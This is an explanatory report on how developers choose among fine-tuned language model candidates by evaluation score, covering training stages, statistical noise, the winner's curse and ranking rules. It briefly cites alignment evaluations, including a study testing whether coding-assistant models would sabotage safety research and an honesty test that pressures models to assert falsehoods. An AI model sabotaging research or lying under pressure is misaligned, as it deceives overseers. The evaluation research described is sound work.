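# Choosing among candidate fine-tuned models by evaluation score

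## Candidate models, stages and evaluations

Developers of language models typically train several versions of a model, score each one on a test, and continue training from the version with the highest score. They usually repeat this process before the model is finished. Much of the work of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, relies on this process. A known weakness is that the winning score tends to overstate how good the chosen version is.

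### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only pretraining, produced George W. Bush's name followed by text about governors, executive orders and an online gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, produced two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

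That further training is called fine-tuning. Developers adjust an existing model on a smaller, more targeted dataset, usually in three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect examples of questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The training works the same way as pretraining, except for the data. SFT teaches the model to answer in the expected form.

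The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on comparisons between responses. A judge, either a person or another model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less computation. It leaves out the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, preference optimisation mostly changes style and tone, though it can do more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairing answers from a strong reasoning model with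 answers from a far weaker one and using the contrast to improve the Olmo model's reasoning.

The third step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates responses, each response earns a reward, and training makes responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, but the reward in this third step comes from a different source, often a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs code against test cases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a common version called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

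Developers vary this sequence. They often skip preference optimisation when building models for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. The open training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight steps. Each step normally starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the final model carries the effects of all of them. Testing a single sequence cannot show which step caused which effect, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested five, including SFT, then DPO, then RL, and SFT, then RL, then DPO.

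### Many candidates from one recipe

An alignment strategy is a combination of training method and data meant to make a model behave as intended, such as SFT on a particular collection of answers. One strategy can yield many models. Developers can change the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, the amount of data, or only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates on a new base model, then a narrower range, then several seeds on the best few settings.

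Each resulting model is a candidate, one of several fine-tuned models the developer chooses from. A stage is one round of training, scoring and choosing, and the next stage starts from the chosen model.

For the SFT stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues trained with four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Evaluating, merging and confirming the results took about another 12 hours. The team used a suite of evaluations to find the best candidates, then put informal questions to each, which the report calls "vibe-tests". They chose a merge of two candidates trained with different learning rates, made by averaging their weights.

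### Goals, proxies and the two uses of an evaluation

The goal is what the developer wants from the model in use. No evaluation measures it completely, if only because it includes how the model will handle questions nobody has thought to ask. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the relation with two functions. G gives a candidate's value on the goal, and M gives its measured score. Developers can compute M, and they hope it tracks G.

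The ranking evaluation is the one whose scores decide which candidate the developer selects. A held-out evaluation plays no part in training or in the choice the developer wants to check. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used a test suite called RULER while extending the length of text that Olmo 3 could handle, and kept a different suite, HELMET, unseen until afterwards. If a developer switches to another candidate because of the held-out scores, those scores become ranking scores.

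### An invented pipeline

Suppose a developer's goal is an assistant that gives the general public correct, honest and useful answers. The developer plans to train it in three stages, SFT, then DPO, then RL. At each stage, the developer picks one alignment strategy and uses it to train eight candidates that differ only in seed and learning rate.

The ranking evaluation has 500 questions on maths, coding and following instructions. A program marks each answer pass or fail, and a candidate's score is the share of questions that it passes. The developer uses the same 500 questions at every stage.

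At the SFT stage, the eight candidates pass 337, 341, 345, 348, 352, 356, 359 and 362 questions. The average is 350, or 70%. The top candidate scores 72.4%, so the developer keeps it and drops the other seven. All eight DPO candidates start from that model, all eight RL candidates start from the top DPO candidate, and the top RL candidate becomes the finished assistant. In total, the developer trains 24 models, drops 21 and marks 12,000 answers.

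The example leaves out the informal questions and the blending that Ettinger and colleagues used. It also has no held-out evaluation yet. All the developer knows about the winners is their scores on the 500 questions.

### Choosing responses and choosing models

Developers also select individual responses by score, which is similar to selecting a model by score. In best-of-n, a developer has one model write n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, leaving the model unchanged. Rejection sampling, in its original statistical sense, means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a test. In language-model training, the term also covers scoring many responses, keeping the best and fine-tuning the model on them. Song's survey uses "candidates" for responses, but in this report a candidate is always a whole model.

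The difference matters because a choice among responses can start afresh with every prompt. Lambert illustrates rejection sampling with a small set of made-up rewards, for five prompts with four responses each:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
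| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best response in each row gives an average reward of 0.76 and uses responses from all four columns. If each column held the responses of a different model, the developer would have to choose a whole column. The first column has the highest average, 0.54, but it also has the weakest response to prompt 4. Choosing a model means accepting all its responses, including those to prompts that were never in the table.

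Generating another response also takes much less computing than training another candidate model. Lambert reports that successful uses of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. A training run for the SFT stage of Olmo 3's large reasoning model took roughly 9,200 processor-hours. Developers therefore tend to choose among a handful of models.

### Capability evaluations and alignment evaluations

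The 500 questions in the invented pipeline make up a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can and cannot do. This category includes tests of maths, coding and instruction following. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it gives honest answers or refuses harmful requests. Researchers also call these tendencies propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the term for systematic patterns of behaviour, from stylistic preferences to value alignment.

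Two tests in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) show the contrast. The capability test uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, with 20 questions from each of 57 subjects. The score is the share of correct answers. The honesty test, MASK, starts from statements that the model affirms when asked neutrally, rather than from an answer key. The researchers then add instructions that press the model to assert the opposite and count how often it does, so a model can fail even if it has all the facts right.

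Alignment evaluations can also be much more elaborate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models, set up as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case.

A good score on capability tests is weak evidence of a good score on alignment tests, and vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025), a study of how models behave under pressure, found little connection between general capability and the tendency to behave safely. Training can also raise one score while lowering another. When Ettinger and colleagues gave their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model a longer run of reinforcement learning, its combined safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the test used. A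 developer who cares about both kinds of result can combine them in one score, or can use an alignment test as a gate that a candidate must pass before its rank counts.

### Goodhart's law and the two ways a top score misleads

Goodhart's law, originally a remark about economic policy, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies it both to developers who chase benchmark scores and to models trained towards a high reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidate models is a mild case. The developer doesn't adjust any model to fit the 500 questions, but a high score on them is still the target, and the winning score can mislead for two separate reasons.

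One is sampling noise, the part of a score that comes from the finite set of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. In the invented pipeline, the SFT winner beat the runner-up by three questions out of 500, and the order could easily have reversed with a different 500 questions of the same kind. Scores also vary when a model answers the same questions again. Ettinger and colleagues scored 14 models three times each on their evaluations and found a typical spread (standard deviation) of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.25 points on the MATH benchmark. A candidate with a lucky draw is more likely to come out on top, so the best score in a group tends to lie above that candidate's true value. This effect, called the winner's curse, raises the winning score by at most about three percentage points on average with eight candidates and 500 questions.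 Sampling noise shrinks as the developer adds questions.

The other reason is proxy error, the part of a score that does not reflect the goal and would remain even with unlimited questions. Suppose one of the eight candidates always ends its answers in exactly the form the marking program checks for, while the others sometimes phrase a correct answer in a way the program misses. That candidate will pass more questions than the others whether the evaluation has 500 questions or 50,000. Its users will not benefit from the difference, because they can understand a correct answer in any phrasing.

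## Training the candidates and ranking them

Choosing the best of eight models is worthwhile only if they differ in quality and the evaluation has enough questions to detect the differences. The developer has some control over both. Before looking at any scores, the developer decides how the candidates will differ, which tests to rank them with, how to combine the results and how large a lead must be to count.

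### What makes the candidates differ

The smallest change a developer can make is to the random seed. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its seed sets the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which responses the model samples. Two runs can differ even with the same seed, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors build up. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) trained a search-ranking model four times from one recipe, using the same seed for three of the runs, and measured noise as the standard deviation across all four.

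Published measurements of this spread run from a few tenths of a point to several points. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs of a baseline method on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) found a spread of at most 1.2 points over three seeds with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. In *Tulu 3* (2024), five SFT seeds of the 8-billion-parameter model averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 across twelve tests, while three seeds of the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

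Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a much larger spread. While comparing training datasets for a model that reasons in Greek, they retrained one configuration with three seeds and changed nothing else. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The weakest model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. With only three runs, their estimate of the standard deviation is rough, at 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

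Scores on alignment tests also change with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness scores of five small Llama models fine-tuned in the same way ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those people make, varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on the MMLU knowledge exam. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the standard deviation of a political agreement score over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the order of the training steps. A developer therefore can't assume that one candidate's safety results hold for the others.

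Changing the training data usually has a larger effect, at least on the skill the data teaches. When the Tülu 3 team removed the safety examples from the SFT data for the smaller model, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Without the maths examples, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1.

Hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, matter too, and the best value of one can depend on the others. The Tülu 3 team tried two learning rates with two mixtures of preference data. The higher rate scored 72.7 with the first mixture and 71.1 with the second, while the lower rate scored 71.2 and 74.4. If the team had tuned the rate on the first mixture and reused it for the second, the model would have scored about three points lower on the second. Training length matters as well. In an early DPO experiment, one pass through the data raised the average score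 from 55.7 to 57.3, but three passes with the other settings unchanged lowered it to 53.4. Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and each can serve as a candidate without another run.

A developer can also make a candidate, called a model soup, by averaging the weights of several others. Ettinger and colleagues chose one for Olmo 3. There is only weak evidence that soups help when their members differ only in seed. The best Tülu 3 soups scored 60.2 and 72.5, against 60.1 and 72.6 for the best single runs, so the team kept the single runs. For a model that makes decisions rather than holding conversations, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found that soups of two seeds scored 0.4 points higher than the average of their members, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.9. In *Project Greenhouse*, the soup matched the best of the four runs on one group of tests and beat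 all of them on another, by margins close to the noise. A soup can still be useful because it can score about as well as the best seed without the developer having to work out which seed that is.

Choosing among candidates that differ only by seed may gain little. The best of eight draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The five smaller Tülu 3 models had a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, so even a perfect ranking of eight such models would gain only about 0.2 points over picking one at random. The larger model's standard deviation, estimated from three runs, was about 1.3 points, which would give a gain of nearly 2 points. Varying the data and hyperparameters produces a wider range of candidates, but this helps only if some of the new ones are better. The length-normalised DPO runs in the Tülu 3 experiments scored between 46.8 and 57.3,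 and several were worse than the model they started from.

### Tests, questions and judges

The ranking evaluation needs at least one test for each thing the developer wants, because a skill that isn't tested has no influence on the ranking. The Tülu 3 team averaged twelve tests covering knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. Two of them, HumanEval and HumanEval+, use the same coding problems, so coding counts twice and safety once. Training data can also contain test questions. The team counted a question as overlapping with a training example if more than half of the question's tokens lay in runs of eight tokens that also appeared in the example. It then removed datasets that overlapped with more than 2% of a test's questions, or deleted only the overlapping examples if removing the whole dataset would make the model worse.

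Tests that are too easy don't separate good candidates. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference-training methods over at least six values of one setting and four learning rates. When the models summarised 500 posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. With a larger model and harder instructions, the methods fell into two groups. The four that train on the gap between a preferred and a rejected response all outscored the four that push each response up or down separately. If the grouping made no difference, the first four would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times.

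A program can mark maths and code, but open-ended answers need a judge. Using a model as the judge is cheap and fast, but model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from models like themselves. How the developer puts the question to the judge also matters. Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, ranked checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images, using about 2,400 examples that resemble real use. Their judge model first scored every answer separately, and they used the average scores to drop clearly weaker checkpoints. But the separate scores were erratic. Correct answers about the total on a receipt got different scores depending on the phrasing, and some wrong answers got 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1.

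The judge therefore ranked the answers of four to six checkpoints to each question side by side. It then compared the closest checkpoints in pairs, and people checked the few cases that remained uncertain. To test how stable each method was, Xu and colleagues repeated the ranking on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples. Their measure of how consistently the same checkpoint came first was 0.38 for separate scores, 0.82 for side-by-side ranking and 0.89 for the final pairwise comparisons. A judge with a steady bias would also produce consistent rankings, so these figures don't show that the top checkpoint was the best one.

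The choice of examples also affected the rankings. Many of the original images contained text too blurred for a person to read, so nobody could say which answer was right. After the researchers removed these images, the share of pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.

Human comparison is closer to what most developers want to know, but it costs more and is also noisy. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), three people judged each comparison between Meta's Llama 2 chat models and rival systems. Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models had similar win rates. Candidates trained with the same recipe are usually similar, so ranking them by human judgment takes many comparisons.

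### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a candidate would pass a fraction p of all the questions of a certain kind that the developer could ask. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A pass then lies 1 − p above the average, and a fail lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

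SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error for a candidate that passes 70% of 500 questions is √(0.21 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within two standard errors of the true rate, so the developer can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 66% and 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error at a 70% pass rate is 3.3 points.

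The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some tests include several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a version of the standard error that treats each related group as a cluster, which is usually larger. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent either. If a model answers the same 500 questions four times, the developer has 2,000 answers but only 500 questions. Repeating the questions reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes clustered errors for this reason.

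### When two candidates are tied

If two candidates answered separate sets of 500 questions, the variances of their scores would add. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, and a lead would have to exceed 5.7 points, or 28 questions, to be reliable. In the invented pipeline, only 25 questions separate the best SFT candidate from the worst, so by this standard the evaluation would not have shown a reliable difference between any two of the eight.

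But the candidates answered the same questions, and a question that both pass or both fail has no effect on the difference between them. Let b be the number of questions that only the first candidate passes and c the number that only the second passes. The difference in pass rate is (b − c) / n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose the winner, with 362 passes, and the runner-up, with 359, disagree on 45 questions. The winner passes 24 of these and the runner-up passes the other 21. The winner's lead is 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the two are tied. Suppose the winner also disagrees with the weakest candidate, which has 337 passes, on 55 questions, passing 40 of them to the other's 15. The lead is then 5 points, more than three times the standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing the candidates on the same questions reveals a difference that separate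 question sets would have missed, without requiring more evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* notes that even unrelated models tend to pass and fail the same questions. Candidates fine-tuned from the same model should do so even more often.

A reasonable rule is to treat two candidates as tied when the gap is less than two standard errors of the paired difference. If every close pair disagrees on about 45 questions, a lead must be at least 14 questions to count. Four of the eight SFT candidates, with 362, 359, 356 and 352 passes, are then tied for first place. The test can't put these four in order, though one may still be better than the rest.

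Eight candidates form 28 possible pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would on average find a false difference in one or two of them. *evalci* therefore corrects for every pair, including any that a researcher might not have reported. It also estimates how many questions a comparison needs. If two candidates disagree on 9% of questions and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, a three-point gap takes about 780 shared questions and a one-point gap takes about 7,000. If the candidates answered separate sets of questions, each would need roughly 3,700 for the three-point gap and 33,000 for the one-point gap.

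The developer can test only the tied candidates on more questions, which takes far less compute than training new ones. The developer can also compare them on a second criterion, such as speed or a safety score, chosen before the results arrive. If the candidates are still tied, it makes little difference which one the developer picks.

All of this concerns models that already exist. It doesn't show that the winner's learning rate or dataset is better, because another run of the same recipe could score differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for that question. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level, a developer needs about

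2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

seeds for each recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could afford neither. The smaller Tülu 3 model had a σ of about 0.13, so four seeds would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points. A developer who only wants a good model can ignore this. It matters if they plan to reuse the winning settings at the next stage.

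### Combining several scores

Most developers want more than one thing from a model, so they need a rule for combining several scores into one ranking. Adding raw scores gives the most influence to the tests on which the candidates differ most. One way around this is to measure what share of the possible improvement each candidate achieved on each test. If the starting model scores 60% on a test and a candidate scores 72%, the candidate has gained 12 of the 40 available points, a share of 0.3.

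For example, candidate A might achieve shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 on three tests, while candidate B achieves 0.3 on all three. The geometric mean for each candidate is the cube root of the product of its three shares.

| Rule | A (0.6, 0.6, 0) | B (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.30 | B |
| Lowest share | 0 | 0.30 | B |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |

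The arithmetic mean lets a gain on one test make up for a failure on another. That makes sense if the tests measure separate uses and users who need one skill aren't hurt by the lack of another. The geometric mean suits a developer who needs every skill at once, because a zero on any test makes the overall score zero. Ranks don't reflect the size of each lead, so A wins by leading on two of the three tests.

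The geometric mean is very sensitive to small scores, which are mostly noise. If A had achieved a share of 0.05 on the third test, its geometric mean would be 0.26, and B would still win. With a share of 0.10, A's geometric mean would be 0.33, and A would win. On a test of 500 questions with a starting score of 60%, the difference between those two shares is two percentage points, or about one standard error. A candidate that gets worse on a test has a negative share, so it may have no meaningful geometric mean. The developer then has to replace the negative share with a small positive number, and the choice of that number can determine which candidate wins.

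An average over many tests can also hide a large loss on one of them. When the Tülu 3 team removed the safety data, the safety score fell 18 points, which by itself lowers the twelve-test average by only about 1.5 points. The team did not always choose the mixture with the highest average. Its final mixture of preference data for the smaller model matches one that averaged 61.99 in its experiments, while another averaged 62.27. The team accepted the slightly lower average because the final mixture included examples that improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions.

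Developers can apply the same reasoning to the answers within a single test. Xu and colleagues replaced the mean score with

S = P50 − β(P50 − P20) + γ(P80 − P50),

where P50 is the median score, P20 is the score that the worst fifth of answers fall below, and P80 is the score that the best fifth exceed. The developer sets β and γ. A larger β penalises a checkpoint more for its weak answers. Compared with the mean, this formula raised their measure of ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85 and lowered the worst-case error rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

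### Gates

If no gain elsewhere can make up for failing a requirement, a developer can turn that requirement into a gate, a minimum score that candidates must reach. A gate doesn't distinguish between candidates that pass, however far above the threshold they score, so the developer still has to rank them.

The order of gating and ranking affects how many gate tests the developer runs. In gate-then-rank, the developer tests all eight candidates against the gate and ranks those that pass. In rank-then-gate, they rank all eight first, then test them from the top down until one passes. Both methods pick the same model as long as each candidate would get the same gate result either way. Suppose the SFT candidates with 362 and 356 passes fail a safety gate and the others clear it. Either method selects the one with 359, but gate-then-rank takes eight gate tests and rank-then-gate takes two. Rank-then-gate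 is attractive when the gate involves weeks of work by human testers. Testing every candidate gives the developer more information, though. If half of them fail, for example, something may be wrong with the recipe.

Gates are also subject to sampling noise. Suppose the gate requires a candidate to pass 95% of 500 safety questions. A candidate whose true rate is 94% will get through about one time in five. If all eight candidates have a true rate of 94% and their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets through. A developer who tests the candidates in ranked order until one passes has the same 83% chance of accepting an inadequate model. If the developer instead tests only the top-ranked candidate and trains a new set when it fails, the chance is about 20% per round.

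A stricter threshold also helps. If the developer requires 483 passes out of 500 instead of 475, a candidate with a true rate of 94% gets through about one time in a hundred. But a candidate with a true rate of 97%, which is good enough, then fails about one time in four.

Llama 2's training included a rule that resembles a gate, but it applied to individual responses, not whole models. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. A response received its safety score as the reward if the prompt was likely to provoke unsafe answers or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. In a test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it.

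### Choosing among versions in practice

After SFT, Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. As new batches of human comparisons came in, they trained better reward models for the next version. They fine-tuned by rejection sampling, using answers drawn from the latest model, and added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, after the fourth version. The report describes each new version as starting again from the base model, so a chosen version influenced the next one mainly through its answers. In the invented pipeline, by contrast, the chosen candidate passes on its weights.

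In each round, the team first compared several variants by their scores from the latest reward models, to save time and money. People rated only the major versions, later on, so a reward model could eliminate a variant before any human rater compared it with the others. To guard against Goodhart's law, the team compared the scores with those of a more general reward model, trained on varied public data, and saw no divergence. It also collected answers from both the new and the previous version in the next round of human comparisons, which tested them directly on fresh prompts.

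Despite both precautions, the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers noticed when they read its answers. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and they report that this largely fixed the problem.

How good the final model looked also depended on the judge. The team's own reward models favoured Llama 2 over ChatGPT by more than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Human raters compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a different set of about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2 in 36% of cases and rated 31.5% as ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

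In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to nine sources of preference data in sequence to measure how much each source contributes to a model. At each stage, they held out a quarter of that source's training pool for choosing a checkpoint. They picked the checkpoint that most often raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model at the start of the stage. They broke ties first by the improvement in how often the model favoured the preferred answer, then by the average size of the shift. They then trained the chosen checkpoint on the next source.

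Their candidates at each stage were checkpoints from a single run, so they differed only in how long they had trained. Tamine and colleagues used new validation examples at every stage, whereas the developer in the invented pipeline uses the same 500 questions throughout. They also set aside a tenth of all the data before training began and used 512 examples from that tenth for their final comparisons.

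## How much of the winner's lead is luck

The winning SFT candidate in the invented pipeline passed 72.4% of the 500 questions, 2.4 points above the average of the eight candidates. That lead would probably shrink on 500 new questions of the same kind, because part of it comes from the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil drilling leases, where the winning company is often the one that overestimated the lease's value the most.

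Here, a candidate's true score is the pass rate it would have with unlimited questions of the same kind. A lead in true score can still include proxy error.

### Splitting the lead

Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the true spread. Each measured score is the true score plus noise, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation e. For now, suppose also that each candidate's noise is independent of everything else. The variances then add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

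Let k(n) be the average value of the highest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's expected measured lead over the pool average is therefore

measured lead = k(n) × √(s² + e²).

To find how much of this is real, consider how much a candidate's true score tends to rise with its measured score. For bell curves the relation is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the measured score. The noise has no connection with the true score, so the covariance is s² and the slope is s² / (s² + e²). If the slope is 0.2, a candidate that scores 3 points above average is on average 0.6 points better than average. This holds for the winner as well, because its rank depends only on the measured scores. So

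true lead = k(n) × √(s² + e²) × s² / (s² + e²).

The rest of the lead, k(n) × e² / √(s² + e²), is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true score.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions, where the candidates are versions of the instructions rather than different models. They note that the result is a form of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the next generation.

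### The invented pipeline

With 500 questions and a pass rate of 70%, e is 2.05 points. The developer doesn't know s, but 1 point is a reasonable guess, since it lies between the spreads of about 0.13 and 1.3 points among the Tülu 3 seeds. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.05²) = 2.28 points, and the slope is 1 / 5.2, or 19%. The winner of eight candidates has an expected measured lead of 1.42 × 2.28, or about 3.2 points, of which about 0.6 points are a true lead and 2.6 are luck.

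The developer can try to improve this by training more candidates or by asking more questions:

| Candidates | Questions | Measured lead | True lead | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19% |
| 16 | 500 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 66% |
| 16 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 66% |

Doubling the number of candidates, n, raises the measured lead by about 0.8 points but the true lead by only 0.15. The true lead stays the same share of the measured lead because n appears only in k(n). Asking eight times as many questions shrinks the measured lead but nearly doubles the true lead. To reach the same true lead with only 500 questions, the developer would have to train about 140 candidates.

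The result depends heavily on s, the true spread among the models. If s were 0.13 points, as among the smaller Tülu 3 models, the winner of eight would have a measured lead of 2.9 points on 500 questions but a true lead of about a hundredth of a point. A measured lead of nearly 3 points is therefore quite normal even when the models barely differ.

The reported score is also overstated most in this all-equal case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that real differences between models can only reduce the overstatement, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. It also shows that as a shared test gets longer, the winner's surplus of lucky passes grows only with the square root of the number of questions. With eight equal candidates and independent noise, the surplus is about 15 passes on a 500-question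 test (2.9%) and 41 on a 4,000-question test (1.0%).

### When all candidates answer the same questions

The calculation above treats each candidate's noise as independent, as if each had its own 500 questions, but in the pipeline they all answer the same ones. If those questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, and this shared noise doesn't affect who wins or by how much. Only the noise specific to each candidate affects these, so e in the formulas for the lead should include only that noise.

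A developer can estimate the candidate-specific noise from how often the candidates disagree. If two SFT candidates disagree on 45 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.34 points. Both candidates' specific noise contributes to that error, so the standard error from each one's noise is 1.34 / √2, or about 0.95 points. With s still at 1 point, the expected measured lead falls from 3.2 to 2.0 points, and the expected true lead rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Testing all eight candidates on the same questions therefore gives the developer a better model, on average, than using a separate set of the same size for each.

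The shared noise still affects the winner's reported score. In this example it has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the whole pool could easily look 2 points better or worse than it is. This error averages out to zero on new questions, but it may not if the developer reuses questions that helped to choose an earlier stage's winner. Randomness in the models' answers is part of the candidate-specific noise, so Hu and Tang expect a larger winner's curse when answers vary from run to run.

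The eight SFT scores also give an estimate of s. Their standard deviation is 1.76 points, a variance of 3.1. Subtracting the candidate-specific noise variance of 0.9 leaves 2.2 for the true differences, so about 71% of the winner's lead is real. The best estimate of its true lead is therefore 0.71 × 2.4 = 1.7 points, which would make its true score 71.7% instead of 72.4%. But eight scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. Under the bell-curve model, a 95% interval for the real share runs from about a third to over nine tenths, so the true lead could be 0.8 points or 2.2.

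Hu and Tang tested how well the bell-curve formula predicts the real share of a winner's lead. They repeatedly drew a selection set from 600 questions that the models had not used while rewriting their instructions, picked the best of four candidates on it, and measured the winner's lead again on the remaining questions. They did this in nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. The formula's average error was 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 questions in the selection set, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

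They also estimated the real share from a run's own scores, without the extra questions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads overstated their true leads by an average of 5.0 points. Multiplying each lead by the estimated share reduced the average error to 0.6 points. Estimates from single runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so the method works better for correcting an average over many choices than for correcting one winner's lead.

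The formula was least accurate when a few candidates were disastrous. One very bad candidate makes the pool look widely spread, so the formula overestimates the winner's real quality. Fine-tuned models can have the same problem. Most of the spread among the three Greek reasoning models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained came from one failed run, which doesn't help determine which of the other two is better. A developer with a pool like this should remove the failed run before estimating s.

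### The winner is still a reasonable choice

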